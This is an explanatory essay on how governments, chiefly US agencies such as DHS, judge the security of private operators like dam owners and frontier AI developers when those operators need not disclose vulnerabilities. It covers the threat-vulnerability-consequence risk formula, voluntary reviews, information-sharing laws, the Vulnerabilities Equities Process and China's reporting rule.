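# How governments assess the security of private operators that need not disclose their vulnerabilities

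## What must a government know to assess a private operator's security?

Private companies own and run much of what a modern state depends on, from dams and pipelines to the laboratories that build the most capable AI models. Governments try to judge how well these companies protect their systems against attack, often without any right to inspect them. In the United States, for example, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is responsible for the security of the country's critical dams. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Risk Assessment Efforts in the Dams Sector* (2011), the department could not order an owner to undergo a security review, so it did not know how well many of those dams were protected. The arrangement looked much the same a decade later, when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had taken over the work within DHS. *CISA Can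 Improve Efforts to Ensure Dam Security and Resilience* (2021), from the same office, describes CISA as responsible for the safety and security of the nation's dams, though it owns none of them. Most are privately owned, and CISA's specialists assess a site's vulnerabilities when the owner or operator asks.

Here, an operator is the company or body that runs a system and controls access to information about it. Some operators are public, such as the US Army Corps of Engineers, which runs dams. DHS had no power to demand evidence from other federal agencies either. A voluntary assessment is a government security review that takes place only if the operator agrees.

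### Weaknesses and incidents

DHS lacked vulnerability data, meaning information on specific weaknesses in a system or its defences, whether or not anyone has exploited them. DHS's glossary of risk terms (2010) defines a vulnerability as a physical feature or operational attribute that leaves something open to exploitation. For example, a missing vehicle barrier is a vulnerability if it would let a truck bomb through.

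An incident report covers something that has already gone wrong. The DHS glossary describes a scenario as a hypothetical situation that becomes an incident when it occurs. A gate at a pumping station becomes a vulnerability when someone forgets to lock it, but it leads to an incident only if an intruder walks through.

Incident reports are a poor guide to weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. A site that reports one successful break-in over ten years may be a weak site that only one intruder tried, or a strong one that kept out ninety-nine others. A site that reports none may have good defences or may never have been attacked. The reports do show that attackers exist and that a method works in practice, and a full account of a break-in usually describes the weakness the intruder used. But that is only one weakness, and the operator has probably fixed it by the time the report arrives.

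### The risk formula

An agency that wants to compare one site with another needs more than a list of weaknesses. FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, gives the usual formula:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, a monograph from an American research organisation on how DHS might share out its grants to cities, gives each term an exact meaning:

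- Threat = P(attack occurs)
- Vulnerability = P(attack results in damage | attack occurs)
- Consequence = E(damage | attack occurs and results in damage)

P stands for probability, E for the expected (average) amount, and the vertical bar for "given that". Threat is the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way during a specified period, and it requires an attacker with both intent and capability. Vulnerability is the probability that the attack does damage once it has begun. In RAND's example, a hotel and a fortified military base are equally likely to face a car bomb, so the threat is the same, but the hotel is more vulnerable. Consequence is the average damage when an attack succeeds. Multiplying the three gives the expected damage over the period, in deaths or money, which lets an analyst compare an airport with an electrical substation.

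Each figure holds only for one kind of attack and one kind of damage. A fence that stops trespassers does nothing against somebody who reaches the control system over the internet, so an operator has a separate vulnerability to each kind of attack rather than a single one that an agency could look up.

Now take an invented dam with a 1 in 100 chance of attack each year, where a successful attack would do $1 billion of damage:

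0.01 × ? × $1 billion = anything from $0 to $10 million a year

Without an estimate of vulnerability, the agency can calculate only an upper limit on the risk, and that limit is the same however well the site is protected. The agency also cannot tell how much a repair would be worth. At this dam, cutting the vulnerability from 0.9 to 0.1 saves an expected $8 million a year, while cutting it from 0.1 to 0.05 saves $500,000. An agency that does not know the starting vulnerability cannot tell which of these it would be paying for.

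*Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2017), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), repeats a warning from DHS doctrine that multiplying the three terms can give inaccurate results, especially for terrorism, because they depend on one another. The DHS glossary calls part of this dependence threat shifting. Attackers choose their targets, so if one of several neighbouring government buildings is surrounded by barriers, they may turn to one of the others.

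Suppose an attack would do equal damage at either of two dams. The strong dam has a vulnerability of 0.1, and attackers leave it alone. The weak dam has a vulnerability of 0.9 and draws an attack with probability 0.02 a year. The average annual chance of a successful attack is 0.009 per dam. An analyst who multiplies the average threat (0.01) by the average vulnerability (0.5) gets 0.005, a little over half the true figure. So missing vulnerability data can distort the threat estimate as well, at least where attackers can see which dam is weak and the agency cannot.

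### Who knows what

The state usually knows most about threats. In the United States, according to GAO, the intelligence office of DHS compiled classified and unclassified material on threats and briefed operators on it. The six industry representatives whom GAO interviewed generally rated this the most useful risk information for owners and operators, perhaps because companies cannot produce it themselves. But RAND considers threat probably the most uncertain of the three terms, since intelligence, history and expert judgement support only crude estimates of the chance that anyone will attack a given target.

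A government depends less on the operator for information about consequences. The operator knows what a shutdown would cost it, but an engineer with a map and census data can model the flood below a dam without the owner's help. DHS compiled its list of critical dams largely without relying on the owners. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General, the department asked state homeland security advisers and federal agencies each year to name the infrastructure whose loss would be catastrophic for a region or the nation. The department could therefore know that a dam was critical while knowing little about its guards, cameras or locks.

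The operator holds most of the information about vulnerability. Its staff know, for example, which door doesn't close and which former contractor still has a password. RAND expects less uncertainty about vulnerability than about threat, because engineers can study it with methods they already apply to space flight and nuclear reactors. But they need access to the system, so the government depends on the operator's permission to study the part of the risk that careful study could clarify most.

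Not every operator has a complete record of its own weaknesses. A DHS security adviser told the DHS Office of Inspector General that dam owners tend to worry more about daily operations than about possible catastrophes, and that a vulnerability assessment probably will not happen unless a regulator requires one. An operator that has never done an assessment has the access needed to find its weaknesses but has not used it, so it would have no assessment to share even if it cooperated fully with the government.

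Assessments rarely combine all three elements. Of the three sectors that GAO examined, DHS had produced complete risk assessments only for transport, and it mostly assessed the elements separately. Lack of access cannot fully explain this, because DHS had no complete assessment for the nuclear sector, where every facility had to meet federal security requirements. A senior official said that his office received very few requests for complete assessments.

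### Four legal positions

How much vulnerability data an agency receives depends largely on what the law requires of the operator. An operator can be in one of four broad legal positions, and its position can differ from one agency to another.

A private operator may have no duty at all to the agency responsible for security. In 2011, the Department of Homeland Security could offer a dam owner a review and suggest improvements afterwards, but the owner could refuse both. The same owner might well have answered to another agency, since the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulated most hydroelectric facilities and state dam safety offices regulated some other dams. Another part of government may therefore hold information that the agency responsible for security has never seen.

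The law may require an operator to assess its own weaknesses but not to submit the results. If the DHS adviser was right about dam owners, this requirement still does some good, because it produces a study that nobody would otherwise have made. But the agency learns at most that the study exists. DHS was in a similar position with its federal partners, which reviewed risk assessments for dams under their own internal rules. DHS could not require proof of those reviews, and its Office of Inspector General concluded that the department did not know whether every critical dam had an assessment or how good the existing assessments were.

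A third possibility is to require operators to report only incidents. The agency then learns about attacks the operator has noticed, but not about weaknesses nobody has exploited or break-ins the operator missed, which are likely to be the work of the most skilled intruders.

The last position is a duty to open systems to inspection. Congress created one for high-risk chemical plants in the DHS appropriations act for 2007. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General, the act and its regulations required security standards scaled to risk, mandated audits and inspections, provided for civil penalties, and allowed the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a plant that did not comply to stop operating. Officials with these powers could see a site whether or not its owner agreed. But the inspections tested compliance with standards, and a plant can meet every standard and still have a weakness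 the drafters did not foresee. Inspection therefore narrows the range for the middle term of the formula but does not fix its value.

### AI developers

Frontier AI developers are companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They most need to protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Weights are unusually easy to steal because anyone who copies them has the model. The developer still has its own copy after a theft, so nothing is visibly missing.

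The formula applies fairly easily to AI developers. Threat is the chance that, for example, a foreign intelligence service tries to copy a model's weights this year. Vulnerability is the chance that the attempt gets past the developer's network security and controls on staff access. Consequence is the harm the service could then do with the model.

Governments can examine such a company in two ways. A capability test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can find flaws in software. A developer security assessment examines how well the company protects its weights, networks, staff access and test environments. The capability test mainly informs the consequence term and doesn't measure the company's security. For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. A test of that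 kind could show that a model would be dangerous in the wrong hands without showing how hard it would be to steal.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American regimes that enforce security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sketches equivalents for AI. For the strictest version, which a government agency would enforce, it lists several ways to assess a developer's security: audits and in-person inspections, incident reports, quarterly risk reports, penetration tests by the government, and protected channels for whistleblowers. An audit compares the company's practice with a written requirement, and an incident report comes after the damage. A penetration test, in which authorised testers attack the system, comes closest to directly measuring vulnerability in RAND's sense, because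 it records whether an attempted attack succeeds. The result holds for attackers about as skilled as the testers, but the strictest regime is meant to protect against nation-states, and a company that would stop a lone criminal might not stop a nation-state.

In one case, the result of a capability test changes what security assessors have to look for. A model that proves good at breaking into computers is itself a possible attacker while it runs inside the developer's test environment.

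## Why do operators withhold vulnerability data?

An operator cannot take back vulnerability data after giving it to an agency, so it has to judge beforehand who will read the data and what they will do with it. In its early years DHS gave operators little help with that judgement. Congress had passed the Critical Infrastructure Information Act in 2002 so that operators would voluntarily send DHS their vulnerability assessments in exchange for legal protection of the contents. GAO's *Information Sharing* (2006) examines the programme set up under the Act about two years after it opened.

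GAO's auditors worked from May 2005 to February 2006. They read the act, DHS's interim rule for carrying it out, and the public comments on that rule. They also interviewed federal, state and local officials, public interest groups and industry bodies, including trade associations for chemicals, oil and electricity. They did not survey owners who had decided not to submit anything, so most of what they learned about reluctance came from people who represented owners or dealt with them.

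### A programme without a stated use

By January 2006, the programme office had received 289 submissions. It had accepted 266 for protection and rejected 14, generally because they did not meet the programme's requirements. The accepted material included vulnerability assessments of individual sites in energy, food, banking and chemicals. The office had also trained about 750 officials to handle the material, but DHS had not yet used any of it to issue an advisory, alert or warning.

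GAO found that owners were less willing to submit information because DHS had not defined what it needed or how it would use what it received. The programme's manager said that owners would not know what to send until agencies had worked out what they needed, but another DHS official said that the department would struggle to decide how to use the information until it received more.

Few agencies were asking for vulnerability data either. The intelligence office at DHS concentrated on immediate threats and did not consider the data essential. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect government networks, had used one submission while investigating a cyber incident. An NSA official saw some value in it, but it had not changed the conclusions, and the agency did not plan to set up its own programme for handling such material. FEMA got more out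 of a submission about dams, which a state had refused to share without protection. FEMA later used the information in general advice on dam security.

An owner could therefore see little to gain from sharing. A council of industry information-sharing centres had already complained that the benefits were often unclear, while the risks and costs were direct and foreseeable. The figure of 289 does not show how often fear kept owners from submitting, because GAO does not say how many considered it and refused. An owner may also send nothing simply because it does not know what DHS wants.

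DHS issued a final rule in September 2006 and described on its website what it collected and why. GAO then marked all four of its recommendations as implemented.

### What disclosure could cost

A company that reports a weakness to one agency may face action from another, such as a repair order, a fine or, under a law like the one for chemical plants, a shutdown. Potential submitters told GAO that they feared future legal or regulatory action. The 2002 act did not protect information that a regulator had obtained independently under another law, so a regulator that found the same weakness could still act on it. The owner might reasonably wonder whether a tip from DHS had prompted the inspection.

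A vulnerability assessment can also become evidence in a lawsuit. If attackers exploit a weakness that the assessment identified, their victims can use the document to argue that the owner knew and did nothing. The act restricted the use of submissions in civil cases, but no court had yet ruled on the restriction, and the programme office expected many companies to hesitate until one did.

Operators withhold vulnerability data because publishing it would help attackers find weaknesses and might drive customers away. GAO reported in 2005 that infrastructure companies kept cybersecurity information from DHS largely because its release could increase the threat to them. In 2010, GAO found that some companies did not want to share proprietary information with the federal government because they feared public disclosure and a loss of market share.

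GAO's 2010 study gives no percentage for the fear of disclosure, which it mentions in its account of the government's side of the partnership. Its survey figures concern what companies expected and received from the partnership. Of those who answered, 98% expected timely and usable information on cyber threats to a great or moderate extent, and 27% said they received it to that extent. The survey covered 56 company representatives in banking, communications, defence, energy and information technology, whom the leaders of industry bodies had asked to take part, and GAO warned that the results did not apply to industry as a whole.

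A leak does the same damage as publication. The 2002 act threatened federal employees who knowingly disclosed a submission with fines, up to a year in prison and the loss of their jobs. The criminal penalties did not cover contractors, who risked only their contracts, and state officials could face much lighter penalties than federal ones. Collecting many companies' weaknesses in one place also makes them more rewarding to steal. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) warn in *Sleight of hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that a shared database of software flaws and intrusions would be a significant target for foreign spies. According to The Washington Times (2017), the US government lost control of classified hacking tools, and attackers then used them against victims in America and abroad.

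Competitors could benefit from the data even if it never became public. GAO gives the example of a company that sells computer security. Its knowledge of attacks is part of its product, and it could lose its advantage if the government passed that knowledge to rival firms. A manufacturer might worry similarly about a security assessment that describes how its plant works.

Onward sharing increases all these risks, because each new recipient is another possible regulator, witness or source of a leak. Under the interim rule, the programme's manager decided which trained federal, state and local officials could see a submission, and the owner had no control over where it went within the federal government. For example, the NSA received a submission because a DHS cyber office asked for the agency to be included. The programme office had already let owners name acceptable readers in advance for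 some submissions, and was considering doing so more widely.

Some companies were willing to share information with the government, and several industry groups wanted to send it to agencies they already dealt with. But submissions had to go directly to DHS to be protected under the act, so the Defense Department, for instance, could not protect an assessment from one of its contractors. The programme's manager thought it too early to change this, because a single careless release by another agency could undermine the effort to build trust. The final rule, however, let other agencies receive submissions on behalf of DHS.

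### Flaws that a government may keep

An intelligence service can use an unrepaired software flaw to break into a foreign computer, so it may prefer that nobody repairs it. In the United States, agencies settle such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which an "equity" is an agency's stake in the decision. The U.S. Government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015), a secret policy from 2010 that the government later released with parts blacked out, sets out the steps:

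1. An agency learns of a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. It enters the flaw into the process and, until the process has run, restricts what it tells anyone outside government.
2. A secretariat, run by the NSA's defensive branch, informs the other participating agencies by the end of the next working day.
3. Experts from agencies with a stake in the flaw discuss it and recommend what to do.
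4. The Equities Review Board, made up of senior officials from those agencies, decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. An agency that disagrees can appeal.
5. If the board decides to release the information, it sets guidelines for doing so, and DHS coordinates distribution to companies and other outside partners. The board can also restrict the information, but the government blacked out the section on what happens then.

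The participants represent cyber defence as well as intelligence and law enforcement. An agency may also protect its own network from an intrusion without waiting for the board.

The 2010 policy expressly covered flaws that private companies had disclosed to the government. Where this information had protected status under the DHS programme, that programme's handling rules would continue to apply. Suppose a dam owner sent DHS an assessment that revealed an unknown flaw in the dam's control software. The owner would presumably want the manufacturer to fix it. But the board could restrict the information, and the owner and every other user of the software might then wait longer for a repair.

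This could happen to only some of what an operator knows, because the VEP covers flaws in products, such as a type of controller that many plants use, and not weaknesses at a single site, such as an unlocked gate or a shared password at one dam. GAO describes no case in which an agency used a submission for an attack, and the NSA's one recorded use was to investigate an incident.

A charter published in November 2017 replaced the earlier policy. According to the White House, it gives officials standard considerations for weighing the national interest when they decide whether to disclose a flaw. The board includes departments such as State and Commerce as well as agencies with protective missions. A critic quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) objected that any administration could change the charter "with the stroke of a pen" because it was only policy.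 A company deciding whether to report a flaw would have to consider that the rules could change while the government still holds information about it.

There are few public figures on the outcome. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lists 39 flaws that the government disclosed to manufacturers or the public in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new submissions, and agencies had first considered the other 10 in earlier years. ODNI did not know how many the manufacturers had since repaired. The 10 older cases show that agencies can later disclose a flaw they had decided to keep secret, though the makers of those products did not hear about the flaws until the following year or later.

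A wary company would find the number of flaws the government kept secret more useful than the number it disclosed. Zetter explains in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that Congress receives the number submitted for review, and the number that agencies excluded from review, only in a classified report. The 39 disclosed flaws could therefore be nearly all of those the government knew about or a small part of them.

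### China's reporting rule

In the United States, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) begins once the government knows of a vulnerability, and companies generally have no duty to report one. China made reporting compulsory. Its industry ministry, internet regulator and police ministry (Duan and Xie, 2021) issued the rule in July 2021, and it took effect that September (Mok, 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*).

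Companies doing business in China must report software flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. Cary and Del Rosso read the rule as covering flaws in products a company uses as well as those it makes. On that reading, it can apply to a plant's operator as well as the manufacturer of the plant's controllers. Researchers may not publish details before a fix is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. As a result, the state usually learns of a flaw while it is still exploitable.

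Cary and Del Rosso traced where the reports go next. The rule requires the industry ministry to share them with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national centre for responding to cyber incidents. CNCERT/CC runs a database whose partner organisations can see the reports. The partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and a military contractor linked to the hacking of Anthem, an American health insurer. An interviewee discussing these findings told The World (2024) that an American equivalent would be a duty to report every flaw to CISA, with the CIA and the NSA as partners in CISA's database.

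There is good evidence that the intelligence service has access to these reports, but only indirect evidence of what it does with them. Cary and Del Rosso could not see inside the ministry's platform, which admits only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number. They cite a 2017 analysis by the security company Recorded Future, which found signs that the Ministry of State Security had delayed publication of serious flaws in a different database and passed them to its hackers. They also cite Microsoft, which reported that Chinese groups were using more previously unknown flaws and called the new rule a likely cause. But Microsoft had less than a year of data, which Cary and Del Rosso accept is too little to establish a trend.

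Cary and Del Rosso infer from publication figures that the ministry was not telling manufacturers about flaws in industrial control systems, the equipment that runs dams, pipelines and factories. The CNCERT/CC database published a few hundred of these flaws a year from 2018 to 2020, and ten in 2022. Some delay was expected, because the database probably now waits for a repair before publishing. But if the ministry had been telling manufacturers about the flaws, repairs and then publication should have followed. At least one foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it reported its own flaws to the ministry, received no reports from it about flaws that others had found in its products, and was hearing much less from researchers in China than before. This fits their inference, although researchers might also have found or reported fewer flaws.

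Other readings of the rule are less alarming. Just after it appeared, Schneier (2021) wrote in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* that it only blocked the trade in cyber weapons, since researchers could still report a flaw to the product's manufacturer, even a foreign one. The Strategist's *China’s vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* accepts that the rule allows for opportunistic attacks but says it also has other aims. Schneier is right about what the rule permits, but if Cary and Del Rosso interpret the publication figures correctly, manufacturers were told less than the rule allowed.

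An operator can become cautious without proof of offensive use, because an intelligence service can read the report and the operator has no say in what happens next. Companies have no say in the American process either, since only government agencies sit on its board.

### When secrecy protects poor security

Some of these fears are also convenient. An owner who says that a leak would be too dangerous also avoids being told to spend money on repairs. Owners can still fix weaknesses they keep secret from the state, but those who would rather not pay can leave them unrepaired without anyone outside knowing.

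For software, Cary and Del Rosso argue that the bodies that verify reported flaws should publish them faster, so that every security company can adjust its defences and manufacturers come under pressure to repair their products. They concede that attackers quickly exploit published flaws, but think the rise in attacks might be short-lived. They also cite figures from the security company Mandiant showing that in 2018 and 2019 only nine days passed between the report of a flaw and its repair.

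This argument works best where one manufacturer can supply a repair to many customers. It is weaker for a dam, where installing an update may mean shutting down equipment, and weaker still for a flaw that exists at only one site. A newspaper report that a dam's north gate doesn't lock may well embarrass the owner into fixing it, but until then the report helps attackers far more than it helps the operators of other dams. A regulator that learned of the gate in confidence could put the same pressure on the owner without the publicity.

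The operators' case also has gaps, because in 2006 the owners mostly feared what could happen and could cite few actual cases. GAO describes no submission that leaked, turned up in court or led to a penalty. That offers little reassurance after only two years and 266 accepted submissions, and the loss of classified hacking tools shows that a government can fail to protect even its own secrets.

A company's refusal to let the government test its systems is also weak evidence of poor security. In 2010, officials responsible for banking and for information technology told GAO that companies gave them little or no permission for penetration tests. But only 25% of the company representatives in the survey expected the government to provide such tests to a great or moderate extent. Federal officials also said that customers might object to the government testing systems that held their data. A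 bank that refuses government tests may already be paying a private firm for the same work.

Money gives a better reason to doubt that an operator's silence serves the public. At the invented dam used earlier to illustrate the risk formula, cutting the vulnerability from 0.9 to 0.1 saved an expected $8 million a year. Suppose the repair costs $2 million a year, and nine-tenths of the flood damage would fall on people downstream who could not recover it from the owner:

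- Gain to everyone: $8 million − $2 million = $6 million a year
- Gain to the owner: $0.8 million − $2 million = a loss of $1.2 million a year

An owner that considers only its own costs will not make this repair, even though the people downstream need it. It also has good reason not to tell a regulator about the weakness, because the regulator might order the work.

People who would be harmed by an attack on the dam would share the owner's fear of a leak, because it would make an attack more likely to succeed. They would also want the manufacturer to hear about any flaw in the control software. A promise to keep the vulnerability data safe therefore would not hurt them. A promise never to use the data for enforcement might persuade the owner to disclose it, but would remove one of the owner's reasons to pay for repairs.

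## How much do voluntary security reviews reveal?

Between October 2008 and September 2011, owners of American infrastructure let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) carry out about 2,800 security reviews, despite the risk of leaks and lawsuits. Each review produced a detailed description of one site. DHS learned much less about the defences of the country's most important sites as a group, partly because many owners never took part and partly because it kept poor records of those who did.

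DHS offered two kinds of review. A security survey took half a day to a full day. A site assistance visit took up to three days and ended with suggestions for improvement.

### How a survey works

DHS launched the survey in September 2007. GAO's 2012 study of the programme describes the steps:

1. DHS gives its field staff, called protective security advisers, a list of important sites each year. They first approach "level 1" sites, whose loss could do damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina or the attacks of September 11, 2001. Next come the far more numerous "level 2" sites, and then others of value, such as those that a state security office has named.
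2. The adviser asks the owner for a meeting. If the owner agrees, the adviser looks at the site's general security, points out gaps and offers a survey. An owner can accept the meeting and refuse the survey.
3. The adviser and the owner complete the survey together. It records more than 1,500 variables under six headings: physical security, security force, security management, protective measures, information sharing and dependencies. Physical security, for example, includes fences, gates, parking, lighting and access control.
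4. The adviser sends the data to Argonne National Laboratory, a government research centre. Argonne turns them into scores from 0 (low protection) to 100 (high protection), one for the whole site and one for each heading.
5. The adviser brings the owner a "dashboard", an interactive chart that sets these scores beside the average, highest and lowest scores of similar sites that have had a survey.

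In a sample dashboard, a site scores 44 overall, the average for its sector. Its security force scores 48, below the average of 70, but its physical security, which includes fences and gates, scores 38, above the average of 30. The owner can enter a planned improvement, such as a better fence, and see how much the score would rise.

The adviser records which defences a site has, but nobody tries to get past them, so the scores do not measure vulnerability in RAND's sense. A score of 44 does not mean that 56 attacks in 100 would succeed, and an analyst cannot put it into the risk formula. The overall score also combines many features, so a site with good guards and lighting could score well and still have one door that lets an intruder reach the control room.

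The longer assistance visit was better suited to finding specific weaknesses, such as an insecure door. The team included a security planner and a systems analyst from the National Guard, and its report suggested specific changes. One report proposed more cameras, barriers to stop vehicles entering at speed, and more guard training. However, DHS could not compare results across sites until it revised the method in 2010. According to GAO, by 2014 DHS planned to end the visits in the 2015 fiscal year and add written suggestions to the survey instead.

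### What owners gain

Reviews are free for owners, and DHS's advisers thought this was the best way to persuade them to take part. In autumn 2011, GAO sent a questionnaire to the 83 advisers who had been in the job for at least a year, and 80 replied. Of the 79 who answered a question about incentives for owners to take a security survey, 66% called free government help a great incentive, and 58% said the same of the comparison with similar sites. Only 10% said so of an appeal to patriotic duty.

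Security managers can also use the results to argue for funding, so a manager might welcome a low score. A representative of one site told GAO that security was among the most important things to management "until budget time". GAO contacted ten high-priority sites, eight of which had received results from a survey or visit. Six of the eight had used them to support proposals for security improvements, though ten sites are too few to represent the rest.

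Many owners waited a long time for their results. DHS guidance allowed 30 days to deliver a dashboard of survey results. Of the 570 dashboards due in the 2011 fiscal year, advisers delivered 24% on time and 60% late, and DHS had no delivery date for the others. Reports on assistance visits took even longer. Only 13% of 206 reports arrived within the 60 days that managers expected, and 51% were more than 60 days late. Ten months after a survey, one site's representative did not know that a dashboard was due.

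DHS advisers also followed up at 610 sites between January and September 2011 to ask whether owners had acted on the surveys. At 126 sites (21%), owners had completed improvements, and 102 of these owners said they had done so because of the survey. At another 250 sites (41%), improvements were planned or under way, but DHS did not record whether the survey had prompted them.

The advisers were supposed to follow up after 180 days, and representatives of six of the ten sites told GAO that this was long enough for only the most basic changes. But more than 180 days had already passed for 402 of the 610 sites, so the short interval cannot fully explain why so few had finished anything. DHS did not ask owners why they had not fixed a weakness.

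### Critical dams

DHS identified several hundred dams and related structures as critical for the 2009 fiscal year. The DHS Office of Inspector General found that DHS had carried out these reviews at 45% of them by March 2011. Of all the critical structures, 34% had received only a survey, 4% only an assistance visit, and 7% both.

The auditors also read 94% of the survey questionnaires that DHS had completed for critical dams. They found that 47% of the owners either did not complete vulnerability assessments, did not share them with DHS, or did not carry out the improvements the assessments suggested. The 47% would include an owner who shared everything but decided against a new fence, and the auditors gave no separate figures for each failing, so the share of owners who hid their weaknesses is unknown. The figure also leaves out owners who had not had a survey.

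DHS advisers said that some dam operators had no authority to release their assessments. DHS could have requested the assessments from the dams' regulators but chose not to in the cases that the auditors examined.

The DHS Office of Inspector General blamed the gaps on the department's lack of authority to require reviews or repairs. That probably explains much of the problem, but DHS needed no new power to ask a regulator for a document. The auditors also did not say how many owners of the unreviewed dams had refused a review, and some may never have been offered one. The auditors recommended that DHS consider seeking powers like those it had over chemical plants, and DHS agreed to look into it.

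DHS replied that it had tightened its criteria after 2009, so fewer dams counted as critical, and that the share it had reviewed had risen. It gave no new percentage. Shortening the list can raise the share without any new reviews. Suppose DHS had reviewed 180 of 400 critical dams, or 45%. If it then removed 100 dams from the list, 80 of them unreviewed, it would have reviewed 160 of the remaining 300, or 53%. The higher figure would be more useful if the 100 dams really mattered less, but DHS would have learned nothing more about the security of any dam.

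DHS also pointed out that federal agencies owned, operated or regulated about 80% of the critical dams on its 2011 list. Other agencies may therefore have assessed the security of many of the dams that DHS had not reviewed.

### Reviews of high-priority sites

GAO wanted to know how many of the reviews across all sectors had taken place at high-priority sites, meaning those at levels 1 and 2. DHS kept its records of reviews in one database and its list of high-priority sites in another, and the two did not share a common way of identifying a site. GAO and DHS each tried to match them for the 2009 to 2011 fiscal years, with very different results:

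| Type of review | Who did the matching | All reviews | At high-priority sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security survey | GAO | 2,195 | 241 | 11.0% |
| Security survey | DHS | 2,128 | 674 | 31.6% |
| Assistance visit | GAO | 655 | 67 | 10.2% |
| Assistance visit | DHS | 652 | 173 | 26.5% |

GAO used software to compare names and addresses, but it had trouble matching variants such as "ABC Company" and "ABC", or "Main Street" and "E. Main St.". Even the lower totals include 106 surveys and 23 visits that were only possible matches. DHS staff checked more than 10,000 records by hand, using their own knowledge of the sites. Their count is probably more accurate, since a person can recognise a dam listed under two names, but an outsider would find it hard to check. DHS began giving each site a unique number with its list for the 2012 fiscal year.

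Both sets of percentages show where DHS carried out its reviews, not what share of high-priority sites it had reviewed. The dams audit measured that share for a single sector. To calculate it, DHS would have to count each reviewed site once and divide by the number of sites on the high-priority list, which changed significantly from year to year.

The share of reviews done at high-priority sites can be low for reasons other than refusal. DHS aimed to do only half of its reviews at these sites and left the rest for sites chosen by state and local partners. It missed this unwritten target in the year to April 2010. By its own count, 39% of surveys and 33% of assistance visits that year were at high-priority sites. Some high-priority sites, such as nuclear plants, already answered to a security regulator, and DHS often worked with the regulator instead of offering its own review.

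About half of the advisers (51%) told GAO that high-priority sites were as likely as others to accept a survey, while 22% thought them more likely and 24% less likely. This is some evidence that a site's importance did not determine whether it took part. The advisers could not say whether the sites that declined were less secure, because they had not surveyed them. If they were, DHS's results would suffer from selection bias, the error that arises when operators who agree to a review differ from those who decline.

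### Why owners declined

Under DHS guidance, advisers were supposed to record who declined a survey and why. In November 2011, the department gave GAO a list of 69 owners who had declined since March 2009, but no reasons, because its recording system had no place for them. The true number of refusals was probably higher, since DHS officials admitted that advisers did not report them consistently. The officials also told GAO that advisers had made 2,946 outreach visits during the three fiscal years, 818 more than DHS's own count of surveys, though some of these may have been repeat visits or ones where the adviser did not offer a survey.

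With no official record of reasons, GAO asked the advisers what they had heard from owners who declined. The table gives the percentage who had heard each reason "often" or "sometimes":

| Reason | Security survey | Assistance visit |
|---|---|---|
| Government already regulates or inspects the site | 53% | 45% |
| Legal concerns about protection and sharing of the data | 53% | 43% |
| Knowledge of a security gap could make the owner liable after an incident | 44% | 41% |
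| The owner declines as a matter of policy | 43% | 38% |
| No time or resources | 35% | 41% |
| A private company has already assessed the site | 33% | 31% |
| The owner sees little threat | 32% | 22% |
| The security programme is not mature enough to benefit | 9% | 9% |

These are percentages of advisers, not owners. An adviser who had heard about liability from three owners in a hundred might well have answered "sometimes". The table therefore shows roughly which reasons were common, but not how many owners declined for each. Owners also may not have told a government official their real reasons.

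A regulated owner may have nothing unusual to hide, and its regulator may know its weaknesses. The legal concerns are harder to dismiss. Owners who raised them were unwilling to sign the statement used to protect their information under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002. Five years after DHS issued its final rule under that act, more than half of the advisers still heard this objection often or sometimes.

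Few advisers had heard owners say they were declining a review because their security programme was too immature. This is the only reason on the list that requires owners to admit to poor security, so they would probably give it rarely even if badly protected sites were the most likely to decline.

DHS was reluctant to press owners for explanations. Its officials told GAO that promoting the reviews too forcefully, or asking too many questions in follow-up calls, could damage relations with owners. Because DHS depended on owners' goodwill for access, it learned less about why some owners did not grant it.

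### Combining the results

DHS also tried to use the surveys to describe whole sectors. From 2009, it compiled summaries for the federal agencies responsible for them. Officials responsible for commercial facilities, dams, energy and water told GAO that the summaries did not help them understand security in their sectors. Three of the four agencies objected to the method. For example, it averaged the scores of all sites regardless of size or importance. An official at the fourth agency thought that DHS had surveyed too few sites.

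The surveys and assistance visits had many questions in common, but other parts of DHS used entirely different tools. In 2014, GAO compared ten tools, six voluntary and four compulsory, that DHS offices had used or required between the 2011 and 2013 fiscal years. All ten covered perimeter security and deliberate attacks such as terrorism. Four left out cybersecurity, and eight did not cover the full range of hazards, which includes hurricanes and earthquakes. GAO counted a subject as covered if a tool contained a single question about it, so the six tools that included cybersecurity may not have covered it in depth.

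The level of detail varied just as much. The security survey ran to 296 pages and included more than 20 questions about guards. A tool for rail bridges had only 17 questions, including one about whether employees were present at the site. GAO's auditors could not tell whether "employees" meant guards or any employee.

Some variation makes sense, since a bridge and a chemical plant need different questions, and different laws governed some of the tools. But it could easily mislead an analyst comparing sites. If DHS had no record of a weakness in a site's computer network, the network might be sound, or nobody might have asked about it.

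Different DHS offices could also approach the same owner, and owners complained of fatigue from repeated assessments. In GAO's 2017 study, DHS said it had since chosen six security areas for its tools to cover and had told its offices how much detail to collect on each. It was still working on an online system for agencies to share the results.

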